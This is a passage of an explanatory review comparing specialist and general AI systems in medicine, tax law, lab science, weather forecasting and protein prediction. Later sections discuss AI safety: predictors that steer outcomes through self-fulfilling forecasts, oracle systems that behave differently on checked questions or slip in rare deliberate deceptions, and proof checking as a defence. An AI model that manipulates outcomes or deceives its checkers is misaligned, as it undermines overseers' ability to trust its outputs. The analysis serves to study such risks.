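The most disputed product comparison began as a 2025 preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in June 2026, with newer general models and an additional test. It compares GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence draws on the medical literature, and its maker estimates that 40 percent of US physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI comes from the publisher of a clinical reference work.

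All five systems took three tests:

- *MedQA*: 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.
- *HealthBench*: 500 items that measure how well an answer agrees with the judgement of expert clinicians.
- *Real clinical queries*: 100 questions based on what physicians had asked language models. Twelve clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the published scores for the first two:

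| System | Type | MedQA, percent correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. On HealthBench, even the weakest general model beat the better clinical product by more than 14 points. On the real queries, the general models clearly did better than the clinical products. According to TechTarget, the clinical products did about as well as the AI summary in Google's search results.

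In the preprint, which tested earlier general models, Vishwanath and colleagues broke the HealthBench results down into five aspects of an answer. As a group, the general models were significantly better at completeness, communication and awareness of context. They reported no such lead in accuracy or in following instructions. The clinical products may therefore have lost many points for leaving things out or explaining them badly, and fewer for getting the medicine wrong.

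Both companies objected. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. The company alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. The preprint lists Oermann's consulting work for Google, which makes Gemini.

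The objections to the method matter more for judging the result. MedQA and HealthBench are both public, so their answers may have been in the models' training data. AI models also did the grading, and peer reviewers worried that these graders would favour general models. In response, the researchers added the real queries and the clinicians' ratings.

UpToDate complained that outsiders couldn't reproduce that test, and the researchers had released only a sample of the questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that an overall ranking by clinicians favours general models because they write more fluently. Even so, Ghassemi and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center, found this the most convincing part of the study.

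A later preprint reached the opposite result, with OpenEvidence ahead of the general models. But OpenEvidence helped design that study and collect its data, and paid the physicians who rated the answers. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company's newer model, Darwin, scored 100 percent on MedQA. That score doesn't settle the dispute either, because OpenEvidence had already announced a perfect score on the licensing examination before Vishwanath and colleagues measured 89.6 percent on questions of that kind. A public test also can't separate the best systems once they get nearly everything right on it.

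Testing models on cases too recent to be in their training data avoids the problem of leaked answers. In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 cases from English and Chinese online medical communities, all posted since January 2023, and they add new ones every week. They turned verified physicians' replies into lists of points a good answer should include, then used a program to grade 38 models against those lists.

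GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2 percent, while the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6 percent. The worry about leaked answers was justified, since 32 of the 38 models did worse on cases from after their training. But GPT-5.2 also led Baichuan-M3 on cases from January 2026 alone, by 36.8 percent to 24.5 percent.

Size probably explains much of this lead, as Yan and colleagues suggest, but not all general models did well. Baichuan-M3 beat several of them, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3 percent. The grader, GPT-4.1, was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured answers written in the style of the GPT series. In a check on 50 cases, its scores correlated only 0.54 with those of physicians.

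The models' errors help to explain why medical training gives a limited advantage. Yan and colleagues examined each leading model's 100 worst answers and found that few resulted from missing or outdated knowledge. In 35 to 48 percent, the model had failed to fit its advice to the particular patient, for example by overlooking another illness, and more training on medical text may not correct that failure.

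The same study casts some doubt on the idea that retrieval explains the clinical products' poor results. Both products use retrieval, which means they look up relevant documents and add them to the model's input. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that this can do harm when the system finds the wrong material or uses it badly. But when Yan and colleagues gave six models access to medical sources, all six improved on the January cases. The smallest, Qwen3-14B, rose from 8.7 to 15.5 percent, while GPT-5.2 gained only a third of a percentage point. Retrieval seems to help weak models most. The clinical products may have done poorly because they are built on weaker models than GPT-5.2, but outsiders can't check because neither company discloses what its product is built on.

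Rodman's own habits fit this pattern. According to Spichak, Rodman uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

### Tax law and laboratory science

German tax law might favour a specialist more than medicine does, because its rules are specific to one country, change often and refer to one another constantly. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) built a model with 28 billion parameters for this field and tested it on 115 university examination questions, worth 1,035.5 points in total. A second language model marked the answers, giving partial credit for each correct legal statement.

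| Model | Type | Parameters (billions) | Score, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 671 | 39 |
| SteuerLLM | Tax law | 28 | 28 |
| Gemma 3 | General | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | General | Unknown | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 | General | 72 | 19 |
| Small SteuerLLM | Tax law | 10 | 16 |

Wind and colleagues conclude that training in the domain matters more than model size. Their results partly support this, since SteuerLLM beat a general model more than twice as large. But a general model 24 times SteuerLLM's size scored highest, by eleven percentage points. An openly released version of SteuerLLM scored 23 percent, no better than Gemma 3.

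The choice of comparison models also favours the specialist. None of the general models was trained on data from after January 2025, and the only proprietary one was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. SteuerLLM's developers also generated much of its training material from real examination questions, so its training covered the format of the test as well as the law.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science. Most questions involve an image, such as a spectrum or a microscope picture. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent, and the four science models averaged 25.0 percent. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 percent, and the best science model scored 29.0 percent.

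The gap is large, but Han and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't separate specialisation from differences in size, training or settings. All four science models also belong to one family, Intern, so a weakness of that family would look like a weakness of specialists. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes three of the general models.

Their error analysis again suggests that a lack of specialist knowledge was not the main problem. The most common cause of failure was misreading fine detail in an image, which accounted for a third of a typical model's errors. A model can learn to read a scale or follow a curve from pictures in any field, so science training has no special advantage for this skill.

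### The same model with and without medical training

Comparing the same model before and after training in a domain rules out size as the cause of any difference in performance. Warner and colleagues did this for several medical models. They combined 19 tests with checkable answers into one score between 0 and 1, which compares each model with all the others.

| General model | Medical version | Score before | Score after |
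|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | MedGemma | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | MedGemma | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The two MedGemma rows are the clearest evidence that medical training helps. The other rows are harder to interpret. The AntAngelMed paper reports the gain shown here in its text, but one of its tables gives the scores as 0.487 and 0.489, which would mean almost no gain. Baichuan-M2 also learned to reason at length before answering, which its base model doesn't do, and that alone may account for the improvement. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its base model, Qwen3, on these tests but beat it on open-ended questions by 0.568 to 0.516. It was also noticeably cheaper to run,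 because Qwen3 writes much longer reasoning.

Warner and colleagues sorted the models that anyone can download into four size classes, and moving up one class raised the average score by between 0.044 and 0.082. Medical training raised scores by about as much, adding 0.057 to the smaller Gemma and 0.041 to the larger. But a larger general model can still do better than a medically trained one. The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.663, while the larger MedGemma scored 0.502.

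Domain training does not always improve performance. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with UltraMedical, a variant trained further on medical text. In one test, the models read a note from a patient's record and chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model got 76.1 percent right and the medical one 74.1 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

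In the other test, the models had to decide whether a term in a note was jargon, meaning a layperson probably wouldn't understand it. The general model scored 58.8 percent and the medical model 53.1 percent, where guessing would give 50. In 368 cases, only the medical model was wrong, and in 367 of them it called an ordinary term jargon. It was also overconfident, so a user would have had particular trouble telling its mistakes from its correct answers.

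The medical model had retained its knowledge of the terms. Keng and Sun measured how much each part of the two networks contributed to the answers, and found that largely the same parts held the relevant knowledge in both. Further training had given more weight to a few parts that made the answer "jargon" more likely. When Keng and Sun reduced that weight, the medical model did as well as the general one.

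This result comes from only one pair of small models, so it doesn't overturn the MedGemma results. The two studies also test different things. Most of Warner and colleagues' tests require medical knowledge or reasoning, which medical training is meant to improve. Spotting jargon requires a sense of which words ordinary people know, and medical texts are a poor place to learn that. Some tasks within a domain, such as writing to patients for a doctor, depend on knowledge from outside it.

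### Data other than text

Language models have less of an advantage when the data are not text. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as the best example of what specialising can achieve. Its developers designed both the network and its training for that one task, and it was more accurate than any earlier system.

AlphaFold shows that a specialist can do extremely well, but not that a generalist would do worse. Goldfeder and colleagues call the specialist's advantage over a general system "plausible" and "expected" without citing any comparison between AlphaFold and a language model.

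There are still good reasons to expect the specialist to do better. Most of what a language model learns from novels, contracts and computer code is of little use for predicting how a chain of atoms folds, so *s* is probably close to zero. Writing out predictions as text is also a handicap. A global temperature map for a single moment, with a value every quarter of a degree of latitude and longitude, has about a million values. A language model would have to write them out one by one, while a network designed for maps can produce them all at once.

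A generalist doesn't have to match such a network if it can use one. For example, a language model connected to AlphaFold can give it a protein's sequence and explain the predicted structure. As with the mathematics prover, the combined system is as accurate as the specialist but isn't restricted to one domain.

### What the restriction itself costs

A user who asks questions in ordinary language will probably get worse answers today from a specialist product than from the best general model, at least in medicine. A specialist does better when something limits the size of the model, for example when a hospital has to run it on its own computers. For data such as weather maps and protein structures, restricting a system to one domain probably doesn't hurt its performance and may well improve it.

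It is unknown how much of the specialists' deficit in language tasks comes from being narrow, because the systems tested were hardly narrow. MedGemma and UltraMedical are general models with extra medical training, and Wind and colleagues froze most of their model's original parameters to protect its general abilities. These studies measure the effect of adding domain knowledge to a general model, so they don't show how a model trained only on that domain would perform.

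To find out whether specialists perform as well as generalists, someone would have to train two networks of the same design and size, with the same amount of computation, one on medicine alone and the other on all subjects, and test both on medicine. The medical network would have the advantage of training only on the tested subject, but it might run short of material, and its training data would include much less about how patients live and talk.

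The effect of a restriction on performance therefore depends on whether it limits what a system may discuss or what it is trained on. A rule that a chatbot may discuss only medicine does not reduce its medical performance, but it leaves all the chatbot's other abilities in place. Training a language system only on medical texts would do far more to keep those abilities from developing, but these studies do not measure how much that would reduce its medical performance.

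## Specialists that predict

Modern weather models show how people build a specialist predictor from scratch, because their inputs, outputs, training data and objective are all narrow. One of the newest is AIFS ENS v2, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put into service on 12 May 2026. It forecasts the weather for the whole planet four times a day, up to 15 days ahead.

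### How a weather model works

The network takes in descriptions of the atmosphere at present and six hours earlier, and outputs a description for six hours ahead. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, a technical summary of the model, each description covers points about 31 kilometres apart. It includes temperature, wind and humidity at a series of heights, along with surface quantities such as air pressure, soil moisture and the height of sea waves. The network also receives facts such as the shape of the land and the time of year. To forecast further ahead, a program feeds each output back in as the newest input, and sixty steps make a 15-day forecast.

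Nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts with small errors, which grow from day to day. ECMWF therefore makes 51 forecasts at a time, called an *ensemble*, and starts 50 of them from slightly altered versions of the present state. The network also receives random numbers, which it has learned to turn into plausible differences between forecasts. If 36 of the 51 forecasts have rain in a certain town at six o'clock, the probability of rain there is 36/51, or about 71 percent.

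The training data come mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. ECMWF trained the network on the years 1979 to 2022, adjusting its parameters 300,000 times. It then fine-tuned the network with 7,900 more adjustments, using the kind of data its daily forecasts start from, for the years 2018 to 2024. The whole process took about a week on 32 graphics processors.

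A network that forecasts well over a single six-hour step may still do badly over ten days, because it has to work from its own slightly wrong outputs. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, describe how ECMWF deals with this. They first trained a version of the network on single steps, then on two consecutive steps, and finally on longer and longer runs of up to 72 hours.

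### Scoring a probability

Training needs a measure of error, and so does anyone comparing two forecasters. For a yes-or-no event such as rain, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the announced probability *q* and the outcome, counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the expected score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

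Lower scores are better. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, a forecaster who announces 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, and one who announces 0.9 can expect 0.25. The first term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when the forecaster announces the true probability. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the weather, which no forecaster can reduce. Statisticians call a score *proper* if announcing the true probability gives the best expected result. The logarithmic measure −log *p* is also proper.

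Temperature can take any value, so a forecast of it is a whole range of probabilities. The usual score is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*x* ≤ *z*])² d*z*.

*F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most *z*, and **1**[*x* ≤ *z*] is 1 if the actual temperature *x* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with a bell-shaped forecast centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. That forecast scores about 0.23 if the actual temperature is 41 °C and about 1.45 if it is 43 °C.

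The score takes a very simple form in the training of WeatherNext 2, a rival model from Google DeepMind. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, had the network make only two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, for each training example, and computed

½(|*x*₁ − *x*| + |*x*₂ − *x*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|.

The penalty is zero if the actual value lies between the two forecasts. Otherwise, it is the distance from the actual value to the nearer forecast. A network that always gives the same forecast twice is penalized for its full error. Wild guessing doesn't help either, because both guesses will often land far from the actual value and on the same side of it. On average, the network does best when its forecasts vary exactly as much as the weather could.

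Scoring a forecast separately at each place can't show whether the whole map makes sense. Lang and colleagues showed this using artificial waves with random starting points. Forecasts with the wrong wavelength scored as well as forecasts with the right one, because the range of values at any single point was the same. They added a second score, calculated on smoothed maps, that distinguishes the two. With this addition, their weather model's maps looked more realistic and its accuracy at individual points stayed the same. ECMWF adopted the method for AIFS ENS v2.

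### Comparison with physics-based forecasting

The older method solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a supercomputer. ECMWF still runs its physics-based system, IFS, alongside the neural network. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the network's errors in 2025 were typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of IFS. Its rain forecasts were about 10 percent better, equivalent to an extra half a day to a day of warning. It placed tropical cyclones more accurately but tended to forecast them too weak. It also needs far less computing power. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, a forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

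The network still depends on physics-based systems, which produce both ERA5 and the starting state, so changes in those systems can affect its accuracy. While preparing a 2026 upgrade of IFS, ECMWF found that the new starting states raised the old network's errors in surface temperature by up to 20 percent, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. ECMWF fine-tuned the new network on data from the upgraded system and launched both on the same day. It is also testing a network that forecasts directly from satellite and weather-station measurements, which it describes in *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

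People have doubted whether a network that learned from past weather can forecast weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that several AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind. But each of those models gave only a single forecast, and their developers had trained them to reduce squared error, which leads a network to output the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30 °C or 40 °C, such a model forecasts 35 °C, which is 5 °C too low whenever the temperature reaches 40 °C.

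*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and numerical ensemble forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a CRPS 25 percent lower than that of IFS. Much of this lead came from avoiding systematic errors. Against IFS forecasts statistically corrected for such errors, the lead was about 13 percent.

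Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. For WeatherNext 2, the share was 9 to 17 percent. The corrected IFS missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2 but gave too many false warnings. Records occurred only 72 percent as often as it forecast, compared with 97 percent for WeatherNext 2.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and got similar results for temperature. The AI models' lead over IFS grew when heat broke the old record by a wider margin. For wind, their lead shrank for more extreme records and for forecasts further ahead. The researchers scored every day, including days when no record fell, because a test on record-breaking days alone would reward a forecaster who always predicted extreme weather.

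### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold and similar systems take the sequence of amino acids and predict a position for each atom, with scores for how reliable each part of the prediction is. They learn from shapes that laboratories have already worked out. Many also use the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

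The older way to find a shape is by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which can take months or years. Experiments still provide the standard for judging predictions. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. One common score for a single chain is

(*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

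where *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position after the best alignment of the two shapes, *P*₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent scores about 84. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median of about 92, which is close to the accuracy of experiments.

At the 2026 contest in Rome, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and then picks the most promising structure, according to Mao and Yang's (2026) report for the Xinhua news agency, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. Picking one makes sense because most proteins have one main shape, whereas weather forecasters keep all their forecasts because any of them might come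 true.

AlphaFold's reliability scores are useful for ranking predictions, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the prediction has an 80 percent chance of being right. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, converted its scores for how two proteins fit together into probabilities. Their method compares past scores with how often those predictions were good enough, and never gives a higher score a lower probability. General language models have recently begun predicting protein shapes too. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that they do this reasonably well with access to protein databases and much worse without it.

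### When a forecast changes the outcome

Proper scores depend on the assumption that the forecast doesn't change the chance of the event. This is true of rain and proteins, but it often fails when people who read the forecast can affect the result.

Suppose a company publishes the risk that a certain bank will fail this year. If the announced risk is below 0.5, customers stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.2. If the announced risk is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.97. The company could announce 0.2 and be right, or announce 0.97 and also be right. But the expected squared errors are different:

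announcing 0.2: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
announcing 0.97: 0.97 × 0.03 ≈ 0.03.

A weather forecaster can't change the second term of the Brier score, but here that term depends on what the system announces. A company that selects its prediction system for accuracy will therefore choose one that announces collapse. Switching to the logarithmic score doesn't help, since the expected errors are then 0.50 for reassurance and 0.13 for announcing collapse. Even an inaccurate alarm can score better than accurate reassurance. If the system announces a 0.7 probability of collapse, the expected squared error is (0.7 − 0.97)² + 0.03, or about 0.10.

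The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem. If the company announced 0.97 for a hundred such banks, about 97 would fail, and its record would look excellent. Yet about 77 of those failures would not have happened if it had announced 0.2.

Selecting for accuracy favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether or not anybody wants it. If the bank's risk with calm customers were 0.01, announcing that figure would give an expected error of about 0.01, and the same selection would favour the reassuring prediction.

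Some forecasts prevent what they predict. A forecast of heavy traffic on one road may send drivers to another, so the first road stays clear.

These problems depend little on how narrow a system is. AIFS ENS v2 forecasts dozens of quantities for the whole planet, while the bank predictor outputs one number about one company.

| What the system forecasts | Can readers change the outcome? |
|---|---|
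| Tomorrow's temperature | No |
| The shape of a protein | No |
| A person's next chess move | Yes, if the player sees the forecast |
| Deaths in tomorrow's heatwave | Yes, by staying indoors and checking on neighbours |
| Whether a bank fails | Yes, by withdrawing money |

The temperature and the deaths are both part of weather forecasting in a broad sense, but the forecast can change only the deaths. So anyone judging the safety of a specialist predictor should give more weight to which domain it covers and who will react to its output than to how small the domain is. Limiting the audience can also help. A regulator who receives the bank forecast in private can lend the bank money without starting a panic.

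### Whether a predictor could steer events

The company in the example didn't intend to bring down any banks, and its system didn't need a plan to do so. Some writers worry about a predictor that would influence events deliberately. pedrochaves and colleagues list two proposed dangers of predictors: they might start to pursue goals, and they might influence people through their predictions. Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story on LessWrong about a machine that can predict almost anything, combines the two. A system that becomes good enough at predicting the world, and gains from being right, may come to choose predictions that make the world easier to predict.

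The reply is that deliberate steering takes an extra step. The system would have to consider several possible announcements, work out what people would do after each one, and pick the one with the lowest expected error. The same loop turns a chess network into a player, with moves in place of announcements. An ordinary predictor lacks this loop and only calculates a probability from its input. Because it never models the effect of its own output, it can't use that effect on purpose.

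The two sides make different assumptions about training. The reply fits a system that developers train once on old records. The network's outputs during training can't change the recorded outcomes, so it gets no reward for steering. ECMWF trains its network this way. The longer training runs do reward the network for outputs that lead to good later steps, but those steps occur only within its own calculation, because the weather it has to match is already in the archive.

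Demski's worry is more realistic when training continues after people have started reading the forecasts, but it still depends on the training method. Suppose the developers of the bank predictor regularly adjust it towards what actually happened, using the procedure that trains most neural networks. If it starts by announcing 0.4, only a fifth of the banks fail and the adjustments lower the forecast towards 0.2. If it starts at 0.6, nearly all of them fail and the adjustments raise it towards 0.97. The starting point decides which of the two accurate forecasts the system settles on, and the lower error of the second has no influence.

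That changes if the developers run several systems in different cities and keep the one with the best record. The alarming system will win, with an error of 0.03 against 0.16. The same happens if they reward a single system for live accuracy and let it try different announcements. Neither method requires the system to model its own effect, so the reply rules out deliberate steering but not this kind.

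The reply also assumes that developers can keep a system from modelling its own effect. This is easy with a weather archive, which doesn't record how people respond to forecasts. It is harder with a general predictor trained on news, because the news may report that customers rushed to withdraw their money from a bank after the predictor's last warning. The system could then learn about its own influence the way it learns any other fact. It would still have to compare announcements and choose between them to steer events on purpose, but it would have the knowledge to do so.

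One proposed remedy is to withhold some forecasts at random and score the system only on those. In the bank example, if customers stay calm when no forecast is published, the withheld cases have a failure rate of 0.2, and forecasting 0.2 gives the lowest error. The system then gains nothing from causing a panic. But its forecasts predict what happens when nobody reads them. If a weaker bank has a 0.6 risk of failing even with calm customers, the system will correctly output 0.6, and publishing that figure could still start a panic.

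## Specialists that answer questions

The question answerers of the 1970s and 1980s were narrow because people wrote all of the systems' knowledge by hand. The best-known of these *expert systems* was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred rules. One of them, in plain English, is that if a bacterium is rod-shaped and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and grows without oxygen, there is some evidence that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

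MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To choose a drug, it had to identify the bacterium, so it looked for rules that could identify one, and then for the facts those rules required. When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor for it. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a 1978 session in which the doctor types replies to such prompts. Each rule also had a number for the strength of its evidence. When two rules with strengths *a* and *b* supported the same conclusion, their combined strength was *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8.

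Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, compared MYCIN with nine human prescribers on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists rated the choices without knowing who had made them, and judged MYCIN's acceptable 65 percent of the time. Five members of Stanford's medical faculty scored between 42.5 and 62.5 percent. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, a book chapter on the same test, explains why the raters worked blind. Raters in an earlier study had not, and had also disagreed about the best treatment, which made the results hard to interpret.

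MYCIN could fail badly on problems its rules did not cover. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1996) wrote that if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first from untreated diarrhoea. MYCIN had no rules about the diarrhoea and no way to detect that they were missing.

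Most of today's expert answerers have the opposite problem of knowing too much outside their domain, because they are general language models to which a company has added documents to search, extra training or instructions. The medical ones know that cholera patients need fluids, but they also know a great deal unrelated to medicine.

### A medical specialist built on a general model

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a prominent example. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) presents it as a step towards superintelligent systems for single domains. Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, expects these to be easier to contain than a general superintelligence. He also expects them to be easier to align, which means getting them to care enough about people not to harm them.

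Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how it works. A single language model plays five doctors:

- One keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with probabilities.
- One picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- One argues against the leading diagnosis.
- One objects to expensive tests that would add little.
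- One checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, MAI-DxO's panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. In a hospital, the system would remain a question answerer as long as a doctor decided whether to carry out the tests.

Nori and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a few sentences about the patient. A second language model held the full case file and released a finding only when asked for it. If the file didn't mention a test, this model made up a plausible result. A third model graded the final diagnosis.

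| Who made the diagnosis | Correct, percent | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, one panel | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, one panel on a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| 21 doctors | 19.9 | $2,963 |

The test put the doctors at a disadvantage. All were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to a specialist, and they couldn't use search engines or other online sources, because the published answers are online. They saw only the 56 newest cases. They averaged about 20%, and the best of them reached 41%, though Suleyman writes that human doctors "max out at about 20%". Every patient in the test was ill, so the results don't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

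Most of MAI-DxO's ability comes from OpenAI's general model o3, which scored 78.6 percent on its own. MAI-DxO adds instructions and a procedure, but no training. When Nori and colleagues applied the same procedure to models from several developers, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on average. Only the product is restricted to medicine, and the model underneath keeps all its other abilities. That weakens Suleyman's use of MAI-DxO as an example of a system that is easy to contain because it is narrow, since the underlying model would have to be narrow too.

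### How people can check an answer

Domains differ greatly in how anyone can find out whether an answer is right.

| Means of checking | Example question | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Machine proof | Can this program ever divide by zero? | A computer, often for only seconds |
| Experiment | Does this molecule bind to that protein? | Days or months in a laboratory |
| Expert opinion | Is this the best antibiotic for this patient? | Several experts, who may disagree |
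| Later events | Which of these research projects will succeed? | Years of waiting |

One field can span several rows. In medicine, a biopsy may confirm a diagnosis, while the choice of treatment remains a matter of opinion. Opinion is also an imprecise standard. The raters rejected more than a third of the choices made by even the best Stanford specialist, so we can't tell from MYCIN's 65 percent how many of its rejected choices would have harmed a patient.

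Judging answers by later events has a different weakness, because nobody sees what would have happened after another answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests a partial remedy for the research projects. The funder pays for the project that the system recommends and for another picked at random, then scores the system on how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

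When checking answers is slow or expensive, people can check a sample. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends choosing the sample at random after the system has answered, so that it can't behave differently on the questions that will be checked. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all prove correct, the true error rate is very probably below 0.3 percent, since a system with that rate would pass only one time in twenty. But sampling is unlikely to catch rare deceptions. If one answer in a million is deliberately deceptive, a sample of 1,000 has only a one in a thousand chance of including one.

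### An answer that comes with a proof

Machine proof avoids sampling altogether, because a computer can check every answer. Suppose somebody asks whether *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. The system answers yes and supplies a proof:

1. If *n* = 0, then *n*² + *n* = 0, which is even.
2. Suppose that *n*² + *n* is even for some *n*, so that it equals 2*k* for a whole number *k*.
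3. Then (*n* + 1)² + (*n* + 1) = (*n*² + *n*) + 2*n* + 2 = 2(*k* + *n* + 1), which is also even.
4. So the claim holds for 0, and whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next. It therefore holds for all of them.

In practice the system writes the proof in a formal language, where every line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The checker is a program that compares each line with those rules, confirming the algebra in line 3 and the form of the argument in line 4. It doesn't have to find proofs, so it can be small enough for people to inspect thoroughly.

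Suppose the question is whether *n*² + *n* + 41 is always prime. It is prime for every *n* from 0 to 39, and a system that judged by examples might well answer yes. But *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim is false and has no valid proof. Any proof the system offers will break a rule in at least one line, and the checker will reject it, whether the system has made an honest mistake or is trying to deceive its user.

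The user therefore doesn't need to trust the answerer, or even know how it works. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can validate proofs from AI systems far more capable than they are, whether or not those systems share their aims. The paper proposes that such systems should also have to prove that the actions they recommend are safe.

Plenty of mathematical software still gives answers without proofs. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) discusses computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as early examples of oracles for a single domain. A poorly designed system might simplify √(*x*²) to *x*, which is wrong when *x* is negative. Sarma and Hay want to connect these systems to theorem provers, partly so that the systems' results can come with a certificate of correctness.

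### What a proof leaves open

The user still has to trust the axioms, the checker and the computer that runs it. A second checker, written by other people and run on different hardware, reduces the risk from a fault in either program or machine.

It is harder to be sure that the formal statement means what the user intended. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The company should have added that the output must contain the same items as the input. If a language model translates the question from English into the formal language, somebody has to read the translation, including the definitions it relies on.

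A proof about the physical world also applies only to a model of it. Engineers can prove that a bridge with certain dimensions will carry a certain load, but not that the builders used the right steel. *Provably safe systems* argues that people can model even social systems precisely enough to define limits on what may happen in them. That seems optimistic, because nobody has a formal definition of, say, misleading a patient.

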